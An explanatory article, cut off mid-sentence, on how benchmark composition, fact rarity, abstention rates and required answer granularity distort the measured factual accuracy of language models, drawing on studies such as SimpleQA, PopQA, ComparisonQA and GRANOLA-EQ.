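# How question difficulty and dataset composition affect the measured accuracy of language models

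## How a benchmark score is made and how question properties can distort it

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to produce text, including answers to questions. To measure how much a model knows, researchers ask it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and report the percentage it answers correctly. That percentage depends on the questions as well as on the model. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) tested the same group of models on four well-known question sets. Their mean accuracy ranged from about 5% on one set to about 43% on another. The sets differ in subject, wording, how obscure the facts are, how exact an answer has to be, and how their builders chose and checked the questions. Any of these differences could affect a model's score.

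### From a question to a percentage

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use an example to explain how their benchmark, SimpleQA, is graded. The question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The gold answer, meaning the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, is Wout Weghorst. A question and its gold answer together make one item.

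To make a SimpleQA item, a human annotator, whom Wei and colleagues call an AI trainer, writes a question and an answer and links to a web page that supports the answer. The question must have only one correct answer. Asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met is too vague, because Chicago and a law firm would both be correct, so the trainer has to specify "which city" or "which company". The answer must also stay the same over time and have been available by the end of 2023. Next, the trainer looks at responses from four models made by OpenAI, the company behind the benchmark, and can keep the question only if at least one response is wrong. A second trainer then answers the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the team drops the item if the two answers disagree.

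The evaluator sends the model only the question. This makes the test closed-book, meaning that the model has to answer from what it stored during training, without a passage to read, a search engine or any other tool. This restriction greatly affects accuracy. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made *SimpleQA Verified* by cutting SimpleQA to 1,000 items and correcting some of its gold answers, and they report near-perfect results on it when models can use tools.

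A judge then grades the response. For SimpleQA, the judge is a second language model, which receives the question, the gold answer, the response and grading instructions, and labels the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response contains the whole gold answer and nothing that contradicts it, so a response that adds the minutes of Weghorst's goals is still correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names Weghorst but adds an unsure guess that van Dijk scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the judge on two.

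Accuracy is the share of items graded "correct". With *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted, it equals *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*). A wrong answer and a missing answer lower it by the same amount, so accuracy depends on both what a model knows and how willing it is to guess. For example, of two 2024 models tested on SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the items correctly and declined only 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%. If the evaluator counts only attempted items, *c* / (*c* + *i*), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rises to 44.5%, above GPT-4o's, which hardly changes.

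Newer models differ even more in how often they decline to answer. *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the revised benchmark, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the items and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% when given only the question. In August 2026 the research group began adding a short instruction to every question, telling the model that this is a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The group then retired its older scores because scores from the two prompts are not comparable.

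### Four benchmarks with different purposes

The four sets that Ellinger and colleagues used come from teams with quite different aims.

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions on subjects from politics to television, each meant to have a single, indisputable answer. Wei and colleagues built it to test whether a model gives correct facts and whether it declines questions it would get wrong.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) present FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions built to test recall of facts that users look up and that Wikipedia contains. They kept a question only if none of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered it correctly without access to outside sources.

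*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading with more than 100,000 questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage in which the system has to find the text that answers it. Crowdworkers wrote the questions with the passages in front of them, so some questions, such as "Which governing bodies have veto power?", make little sense without the passage.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to draw out common misconceptions, for example about the effects of frequent knuckle-cracking. They wanted to find out whether models repeat falsehoods learned from human writing. A response counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is only "No comment".

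For all four sets, Ellinger and colleagues gave their models only the question and a five-sentence limit, and they graded every response with the SimpleQA instructions. This puts the percentages in the same form but changes what two of the benchmarks measure. SQuAD no longer tests reading when its passages are removed. A model that replied "No comment" to every TruthfulQA question would be perfectly truthful under that benchmark's own rule but would have zero accuracy under SimpleQA's.

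### What makes a property a confound

A confound is a property that differs between the things being compared and also affects accuracy, so its effect can be mistaken for a difference in capability. For example, if one benchmark has longer questions than another, length is a confound only if length itself makes questions harder or easier. Length cannot explain a gap in accuracy between two benchmarks whose questions are the same length, even if longer questions are harder.

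Whether a question property distorts a score also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. One of their recommendations is to measure only the target ability. Their example is a benchmark for a skill such as reasoning whose questions also require knowledge of the world. A model may fail such a question because it lacks the fact, so they advise evaluators to test the knowledge separately and adjust the score. In a benchmark of factual recall, that knowledge is the target, so the same adjustment would remove what the evaluator wants to measure.

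The rarity of the facts a benchmark asks about can be part of the skill it measures or a confound, depending on the claim being made. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues wanted questions that would interest many users, but such questions tend to concern popular and therefore easy topics, so they chose the least frequent of the eligible topics. A low score on this benchmark is fair evidence that a model recalls little-known facts poorly, because rarity is part of that skill. Rarity becomes a confound when someone claims that one model knows more than another, but the first was scored on common facts and the second on rare ones.

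The claim can also be wrong when only one benchmark is involved. When SimpleQA appeared, the AI news site The Decoder (2024) treated the low scores as a measure of the models' overall ability to answer factual questions. Two days after the article's date, it published a correction explaining that every question was included because at least one of the models used in writing the questions had failed it. A score of 38% on such questions does not measure how often the model is right about the things people ordinarily ask.

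The builders of a benchmark can sometimes test a suspected confound directly. Lin and colleagues found that the larger models of 2021 were less truthful on their questions than the smaller ones, and they thought the larger models had learned more human misconceptions. But they had filtered about half of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, consistently got right, and this might have left questions whose phrasing happened to be especially hard for large models. To test this, they edited one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia or common sense. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on the edited questions, so the phrasing that the edits left unchanged does not explain most of the failures. Lin and colleagues grant that weaknesses to do with meaning are harder to rule out.

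### Three kinds of comparison

How much a confound can distort a comparison depends on which scores are compared. Suppose there are two models, and every item is either easy or hard. Model A correctly answers 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while model B correctly answers 80% and 50%. Easy items make up 80% of one benchmark and 40% of the other.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Benchmark with 80% easy items | Benchmark with 40% easy items |
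|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 54% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 74% | 62% |

Each score is a weighted average. For model A on the first benchmark it is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78.

**One model on two benchmarks.** Model A scores 78% on one benchmark and 54% on the other. Its knowledge is the same in both cases, so the whole 24-point difference comes from composition, the mix of items in each benchmark. Real benchmarks may also differ in their prompts and judges, and their items usually differ in many ways at once, so a gap like this can be attributed to the tests but not to any particular difference between them. The 5% and 43% from Ellinger and colleagues are an example of such a gap.

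**Two models on the same benchmark.** Both models answer identical items, so a property such as question length cannot by itself create a gap between them. If long questions lower each model's accuracy on those items by ten points, both totals fall by the same amount and the gap doesn't change. A gap arises only if the models differ. One may handle long questions better, for example, or know more of the facts. The mix of items then determines how much each model's strengths affect its total. With 80% easy items, model A leads by 78 to 74, and with 40% easy items, model B leads by 62 to 54. Model A is 10 points ahead on easy items and 20 points behind on hard ones, so if *e* is the share of easy items, its overall lead in points is 10*e* − 20(1 − *e*), or 30*e* − 20. The lead is zero when two thirds of the items are easy, and both models then score 70%. Each ranking is correct for its own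 mix, so a reader choosing between the models has to ask which mix resembles the intended use. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence on difficulty formally.

The ranking can reverse only if one model is better on easy items and the other is better on hard ones. If model A had been better on both, it would have led on every mix of the two.

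**Two models on different benchmarks.** Unlike on a shared benchmark, a model that is better on every kind of item can still score lower here if it takes the harder test. Someone who knows only model B's score on the easier benchmark and model A's score on the harder one sees B lead by 20 points, more than twice B's largest lead in the table when both models take the same test.

Real scores can mislead in the same way. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues measured an accuracy of 17.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 12.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues measured 16.0% for GPT-5 mini and 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, which reverses their order. A reader who compared one model's score on one benchmark with the other model's score on the other could therefore find either model about three points ahead, depending on which scores they used.

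Willingness to answer seems to explain the reversal in the models' ranking better than differences in knowledge do. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted about 34% of the items in SimpleQA Verified and 55% in FACTS Parametric, while GPT-5 mini attempted 40% and 32%. Of the items it attempted, GPT-5 mini answered 42.8% correctly on SimpleQA Verified and 49.6% on FACTS Parametric, compared with 36.9% and 37.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. This explanation is uncertain because each model chose which items to attempt, and the two teams used different judges.

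### How often the mix changes a ranking

The imaginary models were chosen to have opposite strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) offers some evidence of how often real models differ in this way. It uses a collection of 54 existing benchmarks, in which a classifier labelled the items by subject and required skill. When 15 open-weight models were tested on the English items, in 29.5% of all pairs the model that scored higher on science scored lower on art and sports. The collection includes reasoning tasks as well as factual questions, so the figure does not apply directly to factual recall. The comparison is also between only science items and only art and sports items, whereas two real benchmarks would usually differ less in their mix of subjects.

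Models with similar overall scores can still differ considerably within individual subjects. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by at most five points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the same pairs typically differed by an average of 4.7 points within single subjects. Because the overall gap between such models is small, a modest change in the mix of questions can be enough to reverse their ranking.

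The margin of error reported with a score does not cover this risk. Cheng and colleagues report GPT-5's score on FACTS Parametric as 55.8%, plus or minus 2.1 points, which matches the standard formula for a proportion with 2,104 items. The formula accounts for chance in drawing items from one fixed pool, but not for a pool with a different mix. Benchmark builders also rarely draw items at random. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, often alongside other methods.

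Neighbouring models on a leaderboard often differ by less than one percentage point. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) tests whether such close rankings hold when a benchmark is rebuilt from items that do not favour any model family, after accounting for overall ability. Because a shorter benchmark is noisier, it also compares the rebuilt benchmark with random subsets of the same length. Some near-tied pairs changed places, and no model family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

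## How often the fact, the entity or the word appears in text

Studies of models from 2022 to 2026 show that, in closed-book tests, facts that appear often in a model's training text are easier for it than facts that appear once or twice. "Often" can refer to three quantities: how common the words in the question are, how popular its subject is, and how many training documents mention the subject together with the answer.

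### Three ways to count

Word frequency is how common a word is in general text. A researcher counts the word in a large reference collection, divides by the total number of words, and usually takes the logarithm, because a few words are thousands of times more common than most others. A question's score can be the average over its words or the value of its rarest word. This is easy to compute, but a question made of common words can still be about an obscure fact. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. "Choke" is an ordinary word, and the gold answer is Stuart Woods. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

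Entity popularity is a property of the person, place or thing a question is about. Researchers usually measure it by counting page views, links to the page, or recorded relations such as "born in", using Wikipedia or a related database. Page views are easy to look up, but they measure what people read rather than what they write, and they change over time. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, ranked natural disasters by their page views in 2024, which put that year's Spanish floods in the middle tier. Training text that ended in 2023 would contain nothing about those floods. The team also compared several popularity measures and concluded that they are "not interchangeable". The correlation between English and Chinese page views was about 0.6 for rivers and for car models, but only 0.16 for disasters.

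The number of relevant training documents depends on the fact as well as the entity. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents that mention both the answer and the main entity in the question. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Florence and Dante. A question about the name of Dante's mother would have the same entity popularity, but far fewer documents mention her.

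Even this count is only a proxy for what a model saw. A document can mention Dante and Florence without stating that Dante was born there, or it can state the fact with "he" in place of his name. Searching for a name as a string adds further errors because several things can share that name. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, for example. In a test in *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models released with training text in which entity mentions are labelled, looking up passages by these labels worked better than matching strings.

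Many developers do not publish their training text, so Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate the counts for GPT-3 from a public collection of web pages. Such estimates may be good enough for ranking questions, because different collections repeat much the same facts. The counts for TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across the five public collections they examined.

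### Counting documents, then removing them

Kandpal and colleagues studied models from the early 2020s. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, on 2.1 terabytes of training text. They also ran it on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. For each question, they took the most common entity among the accepted answers and the entity in the question that appeared with it most often, and counted the documents that contained both. To check the method, they read one of these documents for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. The document contained enough information to answer the question in 33% of cases and some relevant information in another 27%.

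On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents increased from 10 to 10,000. Smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family showed the same trend, as did the results on Natural Questions.

Counts of documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer, also correlated with accuracy. But among questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, these simpler counts no longer predicted accuracy. Popularity therefore seems to predict accuracy mainly because popular entities tend to appear together with more other entities.

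The correlation could also arise if questions about rare facts were harder in general. One check measured people's accuracy on Natural Questions when they had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This makes it unlikely that questions about rare facts are badly worded or confusing. It does not show that the facts are equally easy to remember, since people were reading the answers rather than recalling them.

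A retraining experiment gives much stronger evidence. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on the remaining text and compared the two models on these questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both models did poorly and differed little.

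Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the drop. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general, which may explain part of it. The experiment also compares training with the documents to training with none of them, so it does not measure how much accuracy a model loses when the number of documents falls from, say, 10,000 to 100.

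Giving the models Wikipedia paragraphs to read removed most of the disadvantage of rare facts. When given the paragraph that contains the answer, the GPT-Neo models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. Kandpal and colleagues also tried a more realistic setup, in which BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, selected three paragraphs. Accuracy rose at every frequency, and most for rare facts, even though BM25 was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for them.

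### PopQA and Head-to-Tail

Two other datasets from this period use entity popularity, which is much easier to obtain than document counts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, because they found that the subjects in existing sets such as Natural Questions were mostly popular. They took facts of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, from the database Wikidata and turned them into questions with fixed templates.

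GPT-3 answered 35% of all PopQA questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of monthly page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the newest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The correlation also depended on the type of fact. Accuracy on questions about which country something belongs to was high at every level of popularity, probably because the models could often guess the country from the name.

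For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun and colleagues sorted entities by popularity and divided the list into three groups, each with one third of the total popularity. The "head" contains the few best-known entities, the "tail" nearly all the others, and the "torso" those in between. Among titles on the film site IMDb, ranked by number of votes, the head contains 767 and the tail more than 7.5 million. Across about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general subjects, GPT-4 scored 40.3% on the head, 33.4% on the torso and 19.0% on the tail.

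Some of this decline comes from questions GPT-4 chose not to answer. Models were instructed to reply "unsure" when they were not confident. GPT-4 answered 23.3% of the head questions and 15.9% of the tail questions incorrectly, so it must have left about 36% of the head and 65% of the tail unanswered. Of the questions it attempted, it got about 63% right on the head and 54% on the tail. The gap is therefore 21 points across all questions but only 9 points across attempted ones. GPT-4 may have skipped only the questions it could not answer, in which case the larger gap better measures its knowledge. Still, an evaluator who discourages "unsure" could measure a different popularity effect in the same model.

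### The same question about a frequent and a rare entity

PopQA and *Head-to-Tail* use different questions for popular and unpopular entities, so the questions may differ in more than the entities' popularity. A rare entity may share its name with something better known, as the 1996 *Choke* does, or the question may require a more specific answer. *Head-to-Tail* controls for one such difference by using every question template equally often in all three groups, but the same template can still be harder for one kind of entity than for another.

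Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) answer this objection in *COMPARISONQA* by including each of their 283,455 questions twice, once about a frequent entity and once about a rare entity of the same kind.

They defined an entity's frequency as its number of relations in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They used random samples of 1,000 entities to find the cut-offs that split the total number of relations into thirds, much as in *Head-to-Tail*. Entities with more than 185 relations counted as frequent and those with fewer than 107 as rare, and they left out those in between. On average, the frequent entities had 628 relations and the rare ones had 76.

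They then paired entities of the same kind, such as two universities, and gave the DBpedia descriptions of both to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The model wrote one question with a blank for the entity's name, along with a correct answer and a misleading answer for each entity. These four answers became the options of a multiple-choice question, so the correct answer for one university is a wrong option for the other. They instructed GPT-4o-mini not to write questions that a model could answer from the name alone, such as where the Sydney O-Class tram ran.

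Three postgraduate students checked a sample of 200 pairs. By majority vote, they judged 95.5% to be good, meaning that the question had exactly one correct answer for each entity. All three agreed on 88% of the pairs. They found that 9.4% of the good pairs still contained a shortcut that could help a model guess.

All the models tested did worse on the rare entities. The table gives the zero-shot results (with no worked examples in the prompt) for four of the models.

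| Model | Accuracy, frequent entity | Accuracy, rare entity | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 74% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 8 |

GPT-4o has the smallest difference between frequent and rare entities, but it also makes few mistakes on the frequent ones. Its error rate more than doubles on rare entities, from about 6% to 14%, while Llama-3 8B's rises from 34% to 46%.

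Lucky guesses also shrink the differences in accuracy, because the questions have four options. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random for the others, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a difference in accuracy is three quarters of the difference in knowledge. Under that assumption, the 12-point difference in accuracy for Llama-3 8B corresponds to about 16 points of knowledge, and the 8-point difference for GPT-4o to about 11.

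The wording of the question and the kind of entity cannot explain these differences, because they are the same within each pair. The quality of the wrong options could explain some of them. Both questions in a pair have the same four options, but GPT-4o-mini wrote one misleading answer for the frequent entity and the other for the rare entity, and the two may not be equally misleading. A model that does not recognise the rare entity may also choose the frequent entity's answer because that answer appeared more often in its training data. The students checked that each question had a single correct answer, but this check did not measure how misleading the wrong answers were. Shortcuts would add to the difference if they were more common in questions about frequent entities.

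The pairs also control how often the entity appears in text but don't measure how often the fact does, a limitation that Zong and colleagues acknowledge. A well-known entity can have little-known facts, as with Dante's mother compared with his birthplace. The two members of a pair may therefore differ much less, or much more, in the number of relevant documents than in popularity.

### Popularity in newer models

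The popularity effect is still large in models from 2025 and 2026, but the reason for it seems to have changed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether a model gets a question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it fails to retrieve it.

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it can supply the answer after seeing the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. It counts as knowing the fact if it can answer four ordinary questions about it without that text. Two of the four give the original answer and ask for the subject. For each question, more than half of the model's gradable responses must be correct.

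Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. When it answered without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points. All the leading models in the study showed the same pattern. They have encoded most rare facts but often cannot produce them when a question differs from the text they learned from. Researchers had usually attributed earlier results to a lack of capacity to store rare facts. The new finding may not hold for facts outside Wikipedia, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text.

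Accuracy also falls for rarer subjects when models write descriptions instead of answering short questions. Braslavski and colleagues had GPT-5 and two small open models describe 3,000 rivers, disasters and car models, and a program checked each statement against Wikipedia. For rivers, the program found support for 74% of GPT-5's statements in the most viewed tier and 50% in the least viewed tier. For Llama-3 8B, the figures were 58% and 25%.

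The checking may exaggerate this gap, because obscure rivers tend to have short pages, which can leave true statements without support. When the team added other Wikipedia pages found by search, GPT-5's figures became 66% and 53%, nearly halving the gap. But most of that change came from a lower score on the well-known rivers, so the added pages may also have caused the program to make mistakes.

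It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the gap has narrowed since 2023, because the questions, the popularity bands and the scoring all differ from those in the older studies. There is also a reason to expect the gap to grow before it shrinks. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions from seven tiers of obscurity. Li describes the accuracy on tier *i* of a model with *N* parameters by an S-shaped curve:

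*T*ᵢ(*N*) = *L*ᵢ / (1 + exp(−*k*ᵢ(log *N* − *m*ᵢ)))

Here *L*ᵢ is the highest accuracy that models can reach on the tier, *k*ᵢ is the steepness of the curve, and *m*ᵢ is the logarithm of the model size at which accuracy is half of *L*ᵢ. More obscure tiers have a larger *m*ᵢ. If two tiers differ only in *m*ᵢ, the accuracy gap between them is small for very small models, which fail on both, and for very large models, which do well on both. The gap is widest when the logarithm of the model size is halfway between the two values of *m*ᵢ.

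This fits the results so far. In PopQA, popularity mattered more for the larger models, and even these were weak by current standards. In *LMEnt*, whose models are small, a larger model learned more of the facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but hardly more of the rarer ones. GPT-5, by contrast, has a smaller gap than Llama-3 8B on rivers, disasters and cars.

Size also seems to matter more than release date. Among 100 open-weight models, Li estimated that accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Li may have strengthened the link between size and accuracy by dropping any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right.

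Some methods for making models more factual widen the accuracy gap between popular and rare subjects. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for statements whose entities appear together in a large text collection. Averaged over six models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, this training raised PopQA accuracy by 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and by 7.0 points for the least popular quarter.

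### What reasoning and search change

Reasoning narrows the gap between rare and popular facts but does not close it. When Calderon and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro reason before answering, its recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, which reduced the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Reasoning helps even with questions that require no deduction, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. The team's explanation is that it helps a model find a fact it has already stored. In the models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

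*Thinking to Recall* (2026) supports this explanation. It measured how often at least one of several attempts at a question was correct, and reasoning raised that rate for every model and dataset. The less capable models gained the most.

The effect was smaller in other tests. On Zong and colleagues' paired questions, step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's difference from 8.1 to 6.9 points and left GPT-4o-mini's at about 12. Reasoning may have helped less there because multiple-choice questions already list the correct answer among the options.

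In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead prompted models to state everything they could about an entity. They scored the responses from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of a model's statements that are supported with the share of the reference facts it produced. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed the F1 of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by at most 0.03. The F1 of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.286 to 0.438, largely because it answered more often. It returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning at all, so these results do not contradict theirs.

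Search can help more than reasoning with rare facts, if it finds the right page. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, which suggests that a fact's rarity matters little once a model can look it up. But every question in that benchmark has a web page that supports its answer, so the results don't show what happens when no such page exists.

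Retrieval can make a model's answer worse when the search returns the wrong text. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one retrieved paragraph for each PopQA question. With the paragraph, GPT-3 corrected its answer to 17% of the questions but got another 10% wrong that it had answered correctly without it. The paragraph contained the gold answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and 14% of those where it hurt. Retrieval clearly raised accuracy on questions about unpopular subjects, but made little difference or lowered accuracy on questions about popular ones.

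Newer systems have the same weakness. In an experiment reported in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers took difficult search questions and removed every document that supported the correct answer. MiniMax M2.5 had answered 44.5% of the questions correctly from memory in at least one of four attempts. When it searched the remaining documents, that fell to 8.0%.

Searches are also more likely to fail for rare entities. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) examines search systems that turn texts into lists of numbers and look for similar lists. It finds that they systematically miss some entities, particularly rare ones. It concludes that adding such a search does not close the gap unless those entities first become easier to find. *Think Before You Link* (2026) shows how search and reasoning can work together on a task other than question answering, linking a name in a text to the right database entry.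 Reasoning alone made no significant difference for rare entities, but a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters and a search tool scored 5 to 7 points higher than a model twice its size that had neither.

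## How fine-grained the answer must be

A question about a well-known person can still be hard if the answer has to be exact. For example, the skateboarder Tony Hawk was born in San Diego, California, in the United States. The city, state and country are all correct answers to where he was born, but they differ in granularity, meaning how specific a description is. Ellinger and colleagues, who use this example, note that descriptions of people vary in the same way, from "Tony Hawk" to "a skateboarder" to "a sportsman".

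Granularity differs from the amount of detail in a sentence. Adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" gives more information but does not identify the skateboarder or the competition more precisely. A short answer can therefore be finer than a long one, as "Elmer Rice" is finer than "an American playwright".

### Why finer answers are harder

To give a more specific answer, a model has to rule out more alternatives. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) counts the alternatives for the places where 1,640 prominent people were born or died, which include 1,092 cities. A model that knows only the continent typically has about 307 of these cities to choose from, compared with about 32 if it knows the country and 4 if it knows the region.

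The correct city also determines the correct state and country, so a model's chance of being right stays the same or rises as the answer becomes less specific. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that Hawk was born in San Diego, 35% for Los Angeles and 25% for New York. If these probabilities are accurate, its best guess on questions like this one would be right 40% of the time for the city, 75% for the state and 100% for the country.

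Ellinger and Groh observed this effect in real responses. They asked four open-weight models when and where people were born and died, and accepted a coarser answer if it was true. They then removed the finer details from the same responses, for example by keeping only the year of a full date, and rescored them.

| Model | Dates, original | Dates, coarsened | Places, original | Places, coarsened |
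|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 87.1% (century) | 31.1% | 58.7% (country) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% (year) | 44.1% | 63.8% (country) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% (year) | 40.2% | 61.0% (country) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% (year) | 59.5% | 59.5% (city) |

The models, questions and responses are the same in both versions, so the gains come entirely from removing wrong details. This makes the experiment stronger evidence than a comparison between benchmarks. But a higher score after coarsening does not always reflect much knowledge, because a model can often guess the right century from a person's name or profession. The levels also differ between models, because Ellinger and Groh looked at the test responses and then chose the level that gave each model the best balance of correct information and errors. For places in Gemma's responses, they chose the city, which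 left its accuracy unchanged.

Finer gold answers also lower accuracy when a model gives a true answer that is too coarse. In one dataset, the gold answer to a question about the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama is the Barbican Centre. The centre is in London, but a judge that looks for the gold answer marks "London" wrong, as it would "Paris". When a SimpleQA question specifies "which city", the required precision is clear, but a model that can name only the country still gets no credit.

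### Scoring against answers at several levels

The Guildhall example comes from *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), which measures how much accuracy changes when coarser answers count as correct. The paper starts with EntityQuestions, a set of questions made from Wikidata facts using templates such as "Where was [X] born?".

For each question, a program looked up the entities in the question and the answer and copied their short Wikidata descriptions, such as "Bengali poet and dramatist". PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, used the question, the answer and these descriptions to write a list of correct answers from most to least specific, with instructions to stop before trivial ones such as "a person". For the author of *The Adding Machine*, the list is "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright".

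About 30% of the names matched several Wikidata entries. Berlin, for example, is also a town in Maryland. The program chose the entry with the lowest ID number, and the team later removed 1,409 questions whose descriptions did not seem to fit. The finished dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. Yona and colleagues checked 124 of the questions by hand and found every answer factually correct. But 6% included an uninformative answer, such as "a music label", and 9% had answers in the wrong order, such as "a public university" listed as finer than "a public university in Utah".

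They scored each response in two ways. Accuracy counts a response as correct if it matches an answer at any level. Informativeness gives less credit for coarser matches. If the finest match is answer number *i* on the list, the credit is

exp(−*λ*(*i* − 1))

where *λ* controls how quickly the credit falls. The finest answer always earns 1, and a response that matches nothing earns 0.

Accepting coarser answers can only raise accuracy, but for ordinary responses the increase was small. PaLM 2-L scored 49.5% when only the finest answer counted and 55.1% when coarser ones counted too. The model rarely gave a coarser answer, even when it could not give the exact one correctly.

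To find out whether the models encoded more knowledge than these responses showed, the team developed DRAG, a method that samples several responses to the same question and asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. For example, ChatGPT gave the academic Mark Bils's birth date as 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 in three separate responses. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates are wrong, but they share the correct year, so DRAG would return "1958".

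With DRAG, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points instead of about 5. For PaLM 2-M, a smaller model, DRAG reduced wrong responses from 50% to roughly 36% and increased correct but coarser responses from 5% to 20%. Another 7% of responses with DRAG were "I don't know". These figures imply that correct responses at the finest level fell from about 45% to about 37%, so DRAG would have lowered the model's measured accuracy on a benchmark that accepts only the finest answer.

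With DRAG, strict accuracy fell steeply for less popular entities, but accuracy that included coarser answers levelled off. Models may therefore know something about many rare entities without knowing the exact fact. Yona and colleagues caution that coarser answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name, and they did not separate such guesses from knowledge.

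The PaLM 2 models date from 2023, but the newer models in Ellinger and Groh's experiment still gave many details beyond their knowledge. The largest has 31 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how often the leading models do the same.

### How Granuscore works

The levels in GRANOLA-EQ exist only for its own questions. Ellinger and colleagues, who found higher accuracy on benchmarks with coarser gold answers, needed a measure that works on any text. They built Granuscore, which assigns a text a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for finer descriptions. It works in five steps:

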